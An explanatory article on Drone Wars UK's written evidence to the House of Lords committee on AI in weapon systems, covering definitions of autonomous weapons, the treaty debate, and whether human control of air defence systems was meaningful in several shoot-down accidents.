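# Drone Wars UK's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on AI in weapon systems

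## What was the inquiry, and what did Drone Wars UK contribute to it?

Drone Wars UK is a British non-governmental organisation that studies armed drones and newer military technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), and campaigns for limits on their use. In April 2023 it sent written evidence to a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee was studying AI in weapons, especially in autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Airforce Technology quoted the committee's working description of AWS as systems that "can select, detect and engage targets with little to no human intervention". The exact boundaries of that category were disputed then and still are.

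Peter Burt, a researcher at Drone Wars UK, signed the submission, which Parliament published as *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*. The submission describes an organisation that combines research, education and campaigning and favours "a human security approach", meaning one that starts from the safety of people rather than of states. Drone Wars UK came to the inquiry with a settled position, as a founding member of both the global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants international controls on AWS, and the UK campaign of the same name.

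That position rested on three earlier studies. *Meaning-less Human Control* (February 2021), which Drone Wars UK produced with the Centre for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, drew lessons from accidents with air defence systems. *None Too Clever* (December 2021) reviewed the military uses of AI, and *Fine Words, Few Assurances* (December 2022) assessed the Ministry of Defence's policy on them. Burt offered the committee no new data. Five of the submission's fifteen footnotes refer to these three reports, and the others mostly to press articles, a book, a journal paper and various organisations' websites. Drone Wars UK has since done more primary research. For *Killing By Code*, it compiled a dataset of British military AI programmes, including three Royal Air Force programmes about which the ministry refused to give any details.

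### The committee and its timetable

The House of Lords sets up each special inquiry committee to examine one subject, and the committee disbands after reporting. The committee on AI in weapon systems had 13 members. Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it, and the other members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary, and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) credits the idea for the inquiry to the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who was also a member.

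Such a committee can invite written submissions, question ministers and other witnesses in public, and make recommendations. The government does not have to accept the recommendations, but it replies to them, and the House debates the report. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers answered 36 conclusions and recommendations. According to Hansard (2024), the official record of debates, Lord Lisvane moved on 19 April 2024 that the House "takes note" of the report. This form of motion allows a debate without committing the House to a view.

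The Lords appointed the committee on 31 January 2023. According to Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*, the call for evidence followed on 6 March with a deadline of 10 April, and Lord Lisvane invited contributions from "both experts and non-experts". The committee held 13 public hearings between 23 March and 7 September, and its members visited Cambridge and Scotland. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023) dates the report, "Proceed with Caution", to 1 December.

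### The policy and the law behind the questions

Much of the inquiry concerned the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a plan to adopt AI "at pace and scale" that the Ministry of Defence (MoD) had published less than a year earlier, in June 2022. A companion paper, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", set out five ethical principles. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* explains that the MoD also used that paper to announce an advisory panel on AI ethics, with members from universities, industry, civil society and the ministry itself. The MoD had no operational definition of an AWS. Its standard was "context-appropriate human involvement", under which the kind and timing of human input vary with the system and its use.

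International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, binds the parties to a war whatever weapons they use. Three of its principles came up repeatedly in the inquiry. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires.

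Tsvetelina Van Benthem, a doctoral researcher in international law at Oxford, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 22 June 2023 that the terms "artificial intelligence", "autonomy" and "human control" do not specifically appear in the law of armed conflict, which consists of particular obligations that call for particular judgements (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). States could therefore agree that human control matters and still disagree about what it means. Van Benthem said that some states, including the UK, wanted to clarify how existing law applies, while others wanted a new binding treaty that would specify the existing law and perhaps add to it.

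The two camps had been meeting for years in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particular types of weapon, and had already affirmed a set of non-binding Guiding Principles. Burt asked the UK to uphold those principles but also wanted a treaty. The British government preferred to keep the whole discussion inside the expert group.

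### The six questions and Burt's answers

The committee invited anyone to submit written answers to six questions. Palantir, a software company that supplies armed forces, quotes the questions in its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023). The table summarises each question and Burt's answer, with the committee's own phrases in quotation marks.

| Question | Burt's answer |
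|---|---|
| 1. "What do you understand by the term autonomous weapons system (AWS)?" And should the UK have "an operative definition"? | A broad range of weapons that apply force after a computer has processed sensor data. The UK should adopt a definition built on the work of the British campaign group Article 36. |
| 2. "What are the possible challenges, risks, benefits and ethical concerns of AWS?" And how would they alter "the makeup of defence forces and the nature of combat"? | For most citizens the risks far outweigh the benefits, and a machine that cannot answer for its actions should never decide to kill. |
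| 3. What safeguards, "technological, legal, procedural or otherwise", would ensure "safe, reliable and accountable AWS"? | No AWS could ever meet that description. States need a treaty that bans the worst systems and keeps every weapon under meaningful human control. |
| 4. Is existing IHL "sufficient to ensure any AWS act safely and appropriately"? What oversight does compliance need, and if IHL falls short, what "other mechanisms" should there be? | IHL is not sufficient. AWS will create situations that its drafters never foresaw, and powerful states already stretch the rules. |
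| 5. "What are your views on the Government's AI Defence Strategy" and the companion policy statement? Are they "sufficient in guiding the development and application of AWS"? How does UK policy compare with that of other countries? | The MoD has put capability first and safeguards second, and has not shown why it needs such systems. |
| 6. Do present laws on AI and weapons suffice "to govern the use of AWS"? Which reforms should follow at home and abroad if they do not, and what stands in the way? | They are inadequate. Burt proposes five reforms and expects powerful states, corporate interests and political caution to obstruct them. |

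In the third answer, Burt defined meaningful human control as requiring that a person who understands the weapon and its likely effects in the situation oversee its use. The committee also asked for views on the makeup of the armed forces, but Burt said almost nothing about this beyond remarking that drones had already changed the shape of war and encouraged targeted killing.

The fifth answer is the most combative. In the foreword to the strategy, the Defence Secretary argued that AI in the hands of adversaries threatens British security, and that the UK must not let them gain a vital advantage. Burt reduced this to "if we don't do this, then others will" and objected that the same reasoning would justify any advanced weapon. Burt also thought the MoD had not seriously considered alternatives, such as reducing international tension or working with other states to stop the technology spreading.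 The objection has force against the foreword as a general argument, but does less to show that the particular threat is small. Burt pointed out that little was publicly known about Russian and Chinese military AI doctrine, and concluded that there was no reason to expect Western systems to do less harm. But ignorance of the other side's doctrine is weak support for any comparison between the two.

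Burt also made a more technical complaint about how the MoD proposed to manage risk. The ministry planned to keep the risks of AI "as low as reasonably practicable", a common test in British safety regulation that requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the gain. Burt thought this too lax for a new technology in warfighting and asked for a stricter, precautionary standard at first, which regulators could relax once confidence in a system had grown. This is one of the few places where the submission allows for trust in military AI to grow over time, and it is slightly at odds with the third answer, that no AWS could ever be safe.

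The five reforms in the sixth answer reach well beyond weapons:

1. an Artificial Intelligence Act that bans the most harmful uses of AI and has no military exemption
2. an independent AI regulator whose authority extends to the armed forces
3. a public commitment to meaningful human control and to a treaty requiring it
4. tighter export controls, including a ban on arms sales to governments with poor human rights records
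5. a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists

Burt modelled the first of these proposals on the law that the European Union was then drafting. That law excludes military systems, so the proposal went a good deal further. Burt predicted that none of the five would please the government, the technology sector or researchers who favour wide use of AI.

### Did Drone Wars UK testify?

In a parliamentary inquiry, "evidence" means anything a committee formally accepts from outside, including opinion. It can be a document or an appearance before the members, and readers can easily confuse the two. When the Lords' report came out, Computer Weekly wrote that Drone Wars UK "gave evidence to the committee in April 2023", which might suggest that Burt answered the peers' questions in person.

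Burt did not testify at any public hearing. The committee held two in April 2023, on the 20th and the 27th, and heard other witnesses at both. No one from Drone Wars UK appears on the witness lists for the other eleven hearings either. For the ninth and tenth, both on 15 June, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee (2023) called the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen and Christopher King of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Computer Weekly must have been referring to AIW0008, which is dated April 2023.

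The 13 lists contain 33 names, but Drone Wars UK reported 35 oral witnesses. The missing two were probably civil servants, because Airforce Technology reported that MoD officials were due to give evidence on 8 March, two weeks before the first public hearing. They are very unlikely to have come from Drone Wars UK, which mentions its own evidence in the passage giving that total only alongside the nearly 70 written submissions.

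Organisations that submitted written evidence could also be invited to speak. Palantir, for example, did both, and its director of privacy and civil liberties engineering, Courtney Bowman, was a witness on 20 April. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee also heard from some of Drone Wars UK's allies. On 8 June it questioned Richard Moyes, who co-ordinated Stop Killer Robots internationally and was managing director of Article 36, the group whose account of autonomy Burt had borrowed. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who had until recently co-chaired the London committee of Human Rights Watch, appeared beside Moyes, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose own organisation had helped to found Stop Killer Robots, joined by video. Taniel Yusef followed on 29 June. The committee listed Yusef as a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but APPG AI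 (2023), a cross-party group of parliamentarians with an interest in AI, had introduced Yusef in September 2022 as a co-ordinator for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

### Commentary from outside the room

Drone Wars UK also published commentaries on its website about the inquiry's first four hearings. Two of those hearings took place after the deadline for written evidence, so the posts include responses to witnesses who appeared too late to be covered in AIW0008.

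The first, Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems*, dealt with two familiar arguments for AWS. Lord Fairfax had asked whether a computer might make better decisions than a soldier because it does not get angry or tired. Drone Wars UK sided with Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross and objected that such comparisons set humans at their worst against machines at their best, with no empirical evidence. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former commander of Joint Forces Command, later made the opposite complaint to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, saying that people tend to compare new technology with perfection instead of with the errors soldiers already make. Neither side had field data to settle the matter. Lord Hamilton argued that an enemy such as Vladimir Putin would ignore legal scruples, so the UK could not risk observing them.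 Drone Wars UK replied that whether states obey the law of war does not depend on whether their enemies do.

At the second hearing, Lord Houghton asked Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office why a fully autonomous system should be prohibited if testing had shown its risk of breaking IHL to be acceptably low. Drone Wars UK called the question "highly loaded" because it assumed a series of improbable conditions. Ovink answered that no one knew what kind of test could reproduce a war zone with civilians in it, and that a human would still have to answer for any deaths. Stuart Russell gave the first point some independent support in June, when he told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that proportionality and necessity depend so heavily on context that laboratory tests for them would be very hard to devise. Burt's submission gives a different answer to Lord Houghton's question,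 that letting a machine take a human life is never ethically acceptable, whatever the tests show.

The third commentary was about the witnesses from technology and defence research. Drone Wars UK thought they were too ready to prefer incentives over regulation and to treat the advance of military AI as unstoppable, but it welcomed their suggestions for reducing the risk of an arms race. The fourth commentary was about the MoD's ethics panel. One of the panel's members, Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, had appeared before the committee on 27 April.

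## Which weapons did it count as autonomous, and why did it want a treaty?

Burt took the broad definition of an autonomous weapon system, as a weapon that applies force "based on the computer processing of sensor inputs", from Stop Killer Robots' leaflet *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021). The group Article 36 wrote the leaflet in October 2020, and the wider campaign also distributes it. Burt left out the leaflet's condition that no person has specifically set where and when the force will occur.

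Read literally, Burt's wording covers a heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a chosen enemy aircraft, because the missile processes sensor data. The group's wording excludes it because the pilot has chosen the target. Since Burt was adopting the group's approach, the omitted condition presumably still applies.

Richard Moyes explained how autonomous weapons work to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 8 June 2023. A commander activates the weapon in an area. Its sensors scan the area, and it applies force when they detect something that matches its target profile, the pattern of sensor data it treats as a target. In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, Moyes wrote that the commander cannot know in advance exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Nor can the commander know what will trigger the strike, because a profile consists of proxies such as weight, heat shape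 or radar signature, which a harmless object may share.

A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a very similar definition, and its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that even a mine would fit it, as a "very rudimentary" example. ICRC (2026) still describes autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

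### Two bans and a set of rules

Burt wanted states to ban weapons that specifically target people, such as sentry robots. The group Article 36 would extend this ban to non-lethal weapons, because it objects to machines sorting people into targets at all. Moyes also gave the committee a legal reason. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on the circumstances, so a sensor cannot determine it from their body, or even from the fact that they are carrying a gun.

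Lord Hamilton asked whether Moyes would still oppose automatic guns on the Korean border if North Korea developed them too. Moyes said he would. He accepted that there was a military case for such guns, but compared it to the case for anti-personnel landmines, which a treaty prohibits, and warned that civilians would bear the burden of keeping out of range.

The other ban covers weapons that people cannot effectively control. Burt included weapons that set their own goals, work too fast for a person to follow, or function in ways nobody can explain. Burt also included any weapon whose target profile can change without human approval or is derived from examples by a computer through machine learning.

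The clause on machine learning goes further than anything else in the scheme. Burt took it from the 2020 leaflet, but Moyes has been more cautious. In 2019 Moyes proposed banning learned profiles where commanders "do not know the actual characteristics" that will trigger force, and so cannot judge what else might trigger it. At the 2023 hearing Moyes called a weapon that goes on learning its profile during use plainly incompatible with control, but did not want to remove AI from weapons altogether. Burt's wording would ban a drone that recognises tanks with software trained in advance and then frozen, while Moyes's position would depend on how well the user understands what the drone might mistake for a tank. The difference is large in practice because almost all modern image recognition relies on machine learning. Burt's rule would be easier to apply, but it could also rule out a learned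 profile that makes fewer mistakes than a crude heat signature.

Other weapons within the definition would stay legal, subject to rules. Users would have to limit the area and duration of an operation and specify the targets closely enough to make the legal judgements an attack requires. The leaflet's examples are missile defences and Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that can search a set area for vehicles with a particular signature. The group still supports this scheme, which reappears in Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024).

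### Three weapons under three policies

The committee classified these weapons differently, recommending two definitions that the UK Government reprinted in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). A "fully" autonomous system could, once activated, "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous system would have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in functions such as identifying or engaging a target. The MoD rejected both definitions and adopted no alternative.

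Three examples show the differences. Phalanx is a gun that defends warships at close range, and its crew can fire it manually or let it find and shoot at incoming targets by itself. The Super aEgis II is a sentry gun with an automatic mode. The third example is a hypothetical loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack and uses a machine-learned profile to recognise military vehicles.

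| Weapon | Drone Wars UK | The committee | The MoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, but legal under rules on its use | Fully autonomous if shooting down missiles counts as "lethal force", otherwise partially | No category. High-speed air defence may justify more autonomy than, say, fighting in a city |
| Sentry gun in automatic mode | Illegal, because it targets people | Fully autonomous | No category, and no separate rule for weapons that target people |
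| Loitering munition with a learned profile | Illegal, because of how its makers produced the profile | Fully autonomous if it can strike without an operator's approval | No category. A legal review before use, and another if an update materially changes the weapon |

The committee's two labels describe how much a weapon does by itself, and neither entails a ban. A gun that shoots at missiles can therefore get the same label as a gun that shoots at people. Drone Wars UK distinguishes the two guns only through its proposed bans, because its basic definition is broader than either of the committee's. The MoD asks whether the human involvement suits the context, so an outsider cannot easily predict how it would judge the munition.

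Every row also changes if an operator has to approve each shot, because a person then evaluates the sensor data and the weapon is no longer autonomous under the group's definition. Burt worried that a technical upgrade could remove the approval step from weapons already in use in Ukraine and elsewhere. Such a treaty would have to regulate a software setting as well as a type of weapon, and Burt did not explain how inspectors could enforce that.

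### Did campaigners exempt Phalanx?

When the Lords debated the committee's report in April 2024, Lord Hamilton complained about the witnesses from Stop Killer Robots. According to Hansard, he recalled that when the committee asked them about the Phalanx missile defence system, "they said that this did not apply to that". This is a fair but loose summary of what Moyes told the committee, which was that missile defences work like autonomous weapon systems but remain under effective control.

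It describes the first exchange on the subject poorly. At the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 27 April 2023, Lord Hamilton asked Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, which belongs to the campaign, whether the Royal Navy should scrap Phalanx. Coyle said the ban should cover systems with a human target. Lord Hamilton replied that an attacking aircraft would have a human in it. Lord Lisvane concluded that Coyle would ban Phalanx, and Coyle answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

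The lenient treatment of missile defence follows from the scheme. The Dutch peace organisation PAX gives some of the reasons in *Increasing Complexity* (2023). The user of an older defensive system is on site and can switch it off when circumstances change, and the system's target is simple, a projectile in the sky. Burt was less reassured, and listed several fatal accidents with air defence systems in the same answer.

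Lord Hamilton's remark about the aircraft is harder to answer. The group's test is whether the target profile represents a person. Phalanx targets a fast incoming object and Brimstone a vehicle, so both pass the test, even if there is a crew inside. The distinction is defensible because, as Hinds told the committee, military equipment is much more stable in its legal character than, for example, a hospital that soldiers temporarily use as a base. But a Brimstone that finds a tank and kills its crew still violates Burt's principle that a machine must never take a human life, and the scheme permits it. To remove this contradiction, Burt would have had to weaken the principle or extend the ban to weapons that target crewed vehicles and aircraft.

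Burt was probably wording things loosely, rather than repeating the same mistake, in claiming that no AWS could ever be "safe, reliable, and accountable". Under the broad definition, that claim covers air defences, which Burt only wanted to regulate. But the phrase comes from the committee's question, and Burt opened the answer by referring to "AI-enabled autonomous weapons", a narrower group. Two answers earlier, Burt had also called existing air defences "not completely autonomous". A state can sensibly regulate something that will never be entirely safe, as it does with explosives. But the proposed rules exist to keep a person answerable for the weapon, so if they work, the claim is false for the weapons they cover. Burt needed to limit it to weapons outside human control.

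### Why ministers would not define the term

The UK's former definition required an autonomous weapon to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which the group Article 36 dismissed as science fiction. According to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, an earlier Lords committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world in 2018 and asked the government to change it within eight months. By 2023 the government had no definition. In evidence that the later committee reproduced in *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the ministry said that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation" and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date.

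In February 2024 ministers said more directly that they feared others would treat any official definition as "the starting point for a new legal instrument" to prohibit some systems. They called this a threat to British defence interests. They also objected that the committee's definitions were based on what a system could do, not on the controls around it. A ban using those definitions might cover a weapon that its users never allowed to act autonomously.

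They had some academic support from Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex. He had told the committee that many definitions would include homing missiles from the 1980s, and that AI could do harm at earlier stages of targeting even if no autonomous weapon was involved. But Lubell agreed that a treaty on a category of weapons would have to define that category. Christian Enemark, another professor giving evidence, said the UK seemed "a bit of an international outlier" on the question, according to a transcript from UK Parliament.

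Lord Browne was the sharpest critic in the Lords debate of the government's refusal to define autonomous weapons. He said that making policy on them without a definition was like making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret and whose existence is only a rumour. Even a provisional definition, he argued, would reveal the government's current thinking. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the Labour opposition, thought that the lack of an agreed definition must make conversations with partners harder. Earl Attlee was "relaxed" about the lack of one, because a definition might exclude developments that nobody had anticipated.

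In the government's reply, ministers feared that a definition would cover too much, while Attlee feared it would cover too little. A definition based on what a weapon does, rather than the technology it uses, partly addresses Attlee's concern. The ministers' fear looks exaggerated, because the US defence department has its own definition and the United States has still resisted a treaty. Hinds had even told the committee that the Red Cross definition "aligns quite closely with the proposals by the UK".

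The refusal also weakens one of the government's assurances. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister in the debate, told peers that the UK did not possess fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing them. Nobody can check this without a definition. Under the committee's definition, a Phalanx in automatic mode might well count as one.

Drone Wars UK thought ministers had revealed that their real reason for not defining autonomous weapons was opposition to a treaty. In *Proceed in Harmony*, it called their appeal to existing law unconvincing and ridiculed the suggestion that a definition would make the UK more vulnerable to Russia. It was right about the motive, which ministers had more or less admitted. But in ridiculing the point about Russia, it missed their argument that a later ban would bind the UK and leave less scrupulous states free.

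### Would a treaty add anything?

Burt's point that the drafters of international humanitarian law (IHL) never foresaw autonomous weapon systems is by itself a weak reason for a treaty. IHL consists largely of general principles, and the rule against attacking civilians applies to a new weapon even if nobody foresaw it. Ministers took this view when they called IHL an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework".

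Moyes made a better version of the argument. IHL requires commanders to judge particular attacks in particular circumstances, but it does not specify how large an area or how long a period a single judgement can cover. A commander who releases a weapon to search a whole province for a week may not have judged an attack. Moyes wanted explicit duties to understand a weapon and to limit the area and duration of its use. Moyes conceded that these duties could count as an interpretation of existing law, and that only the ban on targeting people would differ in this respect. So on the rules for use, the two sides disagree less about how a responsible army should behave than about whether states should jointly write the rules down. The government relies partly on national weapons reviews, the legal checks on new weapons that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Moyes objected that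 states carry these out separately and often in secret, so no shared standard can develop.

Burt also believed that powerful states change the law by breaking it. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, told the newspaper Haaretz in 2009 that "International law progresses through violations". Reisner was talking about targeted killing, but Burt expected the same pattern with AWS. A state would deploy the weapon first, then find a legal justification for it and wait for other states to get used to it. Burt wanted a treaty to settle the rule in advance and to make the use of weapons outside human control a war crime, which would make this tactic riskier.

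A state that is willing to break existing law may also break a treaty, or never sign it. The Earl of Erroll reminded the Lords that the convention on cluster munitions binds the UK but not "one or two very serious countries", including an ally. The group Article 36 hopes that a clear rule will influence even states that don't sign up to it. Moyes pointed out that armies have long been able to build machines that kill people automatically and have generally chosen not to use them. That restraint is encouraging, but armies have shown it without a treaty.

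Minto told the Lords that a swift agreement on an international instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries". Attlee's more concrete objection concerned jamming, which both sides use against drones in Ukraine. Attlee argued that an army fighting for survival would have to use drones that choose their own targets once jamming had cut the link to their operators, unless a treaty forbade it, and that such a treaty would be hard to negotiate. Burt did not discuss jamming. Moyes's version of the scheme would allow some of these drones, if they attack only vehicles within a limited area and their users understand the target profile. Burt's ban on learned profiles would rule out most of those.

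### The count of states and the talks in Geneva

Burt told the committee that "a majority of nations (87)" supported a binding instrument, 11 opposed it and 36 had not declared a position. The figures came from the website Automated Decision Research. They add up to 134, so the 87 were a majority of the states counted but not of the UN's 193 members.

Burt added that the supporters included "'adversaries' such as China and Iran". China did support a binding instrument, but not the one that Burt wanted. In 2018 it told the UN expert group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose to ban their development, and it defined them so narrowly that a weapon qualified only if nobody could stop it once it had started. China could sign a treaty on those terms and keep all three of the weapons in the table above. Mariarosaria Taddeo complained to the committee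 that states had cynically set "almost sci-fi requirements" in their definitions, but she did not name any states.

The British government opposed a treaty but took part in the talks. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on weapons that by their nature cannot comply with IHL. It supported the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons that autumn, as Moyes had urged. It also accepted a new mandate for the expert group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2025 "without prejudging its nature". The mandate put off the main dispute, over whether the instrument would be binding.

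The dispute peaked in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a new count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts may have used different methods, so the difference may not represent 11 new supporters. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

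The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report after an all-night session that ended early on 21 November. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

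The decision needed consensus, so the UK must have accepted it. It keeps the subject in the forum that British ministers preferred in 2024. In June 2023, Moyes had predicted an international legal instrument within three to five years, and the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross had called for one by 2026. By the end of that year, governments had not even agreed to start negotiating one.

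## When is human control of a weapon meaningful?

The treaty that Burt wanted would put every weapon under meaningful human control, a phrase that the group Article 36 coined in 2013. Burt's definition breaks down into three conditions:

1. A person operates the weapon and exercises oversight of it.
2. That person understands how the weapon functions.
3. That person is aware of the consequences of using it in the given situation.

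Someone can press the button and still fail any of these tests. An operator with only a few seconds to veto an attack barely oversees it. An operator who has forgotten that the system is in automatic mode does not understand what it is about to do. An operator who fully understands the system may still be unable to tell whether a symbol on the screen is a bomber or an airliner.

### The air defence study

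Burt's evidence that control fails in practice comes almost entirely from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined five cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. They concluded that as computers took over more tasks, operators changed from active controllers into passive supervisors. Their remaining job was both minimal and "impossibly complex", because an operator who normally has little to do must suddenly work out whether the machine is wrong.

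Bode and Watts gave three reasons why operators cannot deliberate properly: the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on the people supervising them. Burt made the stronger claim that these were the three main causes of the accidents. Watts was more careful in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, telling the same inquiry that operators "appear to have found it difficult" to exercise control in certain situations. Watts also warned that manufacturers' brochures, official factsheets and press reports, on which the catalogue relies, generally cannot show what part an operator plays in authorising a strike.

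The study's five cases are all failures, so they can show how control breaks down, but not how often, or whether less automated weapons would have made fewer mistakes. The study is also not independent support for the submission, because Bode and Watts thank both Burt and Richard Moyes for comments on drafts.

### One minute over Kuwait

The best documented of the five accidents happened in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. An American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings.

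The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. These criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The symbol on the crew's screen indicated a missile coming directly at them.

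The crew's only quick check was an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. Nor could the crew easily consult a wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

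The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

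The Patriot crew operated the weapon and chose to launch, so whether they had meaningful control depends on whether they were "aware" of the consequences. Burt left open what awareness requires. If it means being right about the target, then every honest mistake is a loss of control, including a rifleman's. If a reasonable belief is enough, the crew may well have had meaningful control. Bode and Watts's condition fits this case better, because it requires operators to be able to scrutinise the system's assessment, for example by consulting other sources. The Patriot crew could not do that, and the submission's test would be stronger if it included this condition.

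The accident also had causes other than automation. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's faulty transponder and the planning of its route home. Another was the "autonomous" operation of the battery, but this meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Bode and Watts write that the targeting algorithm "was trained on a data set", which suggests machine learning, but the inquiry describes programmed criteria.

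The second Patriot accident is better evidence for Burt. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it. The officer did not know, or did not remember, that the order would cause a launch.

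### Was automation to blame for the airliners?

| Aircraft | Weapon | Deaths | Time to decide | Who or what launched the missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis, on a US cruiser | 290 | About four minutes | The captain decided to fire |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | 2 | About one minute | The crew |
| US Navy F-18, 2003 | Patriot | 1 | Unclear | The system, after an order to make launchers ready |
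| Malaysia Airlines MH17, 2014 | Buk | 298 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine International Airlines PS752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About ten seconds | Probably the operator |

In the Iran Air case, the computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew of the USS Vincennes told their captain that it was descending, which suggested an attack. (Bode and Watts reverse this in one later passage.) The system's design probably contributed. It had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. Yet the captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis, who had the same radar data, judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so stress may explain as much of the difference as software does.

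MH17 is the weakest example. The launcher seems to have been operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it, and its crew probably had no access to civil air traffic data. Bode and Watts acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the process was automatic. A crew with the same information and a fully manual weapon could have made the same mistake.

The main account of PS752 comes from the Iranian force that shot it down. Its commander said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and could not reach superiors for authorisation. Bode and Watts infer that the weapon was probably in manual mode, since an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. If so, the mistake was the operator's, made with very little time to decide because the system was short-range and on high alert.

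Bode and Watts fairly reply that talk of "human error" blames junior operators for how others designed and deployed the system. But bad displays, missing radios and poor training can be fixed without a treaty. Burt claims that automation made human control meaningless and so caused these disasters. That fits the F-18 case well and the Tornado and Iran Air 655 cases partly, but the evidence does not establish it for MH17 and PS752.

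### Would more supervision help?

The finding about passive supervisors has firmer support than the list of accidents. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble with Patriot's automatic mode. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of the air defence school asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that expecting them to supervise it reliably is often unreasonable.

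This is a problem for any rule that simply requires a human supervisor. American air defences had operated for roughly 20 years under a legal requirement of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley found that the requirement had little effect and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet it. A treaty that demanded "meaningful" control without stating the conditions for it could easily have as little effect.

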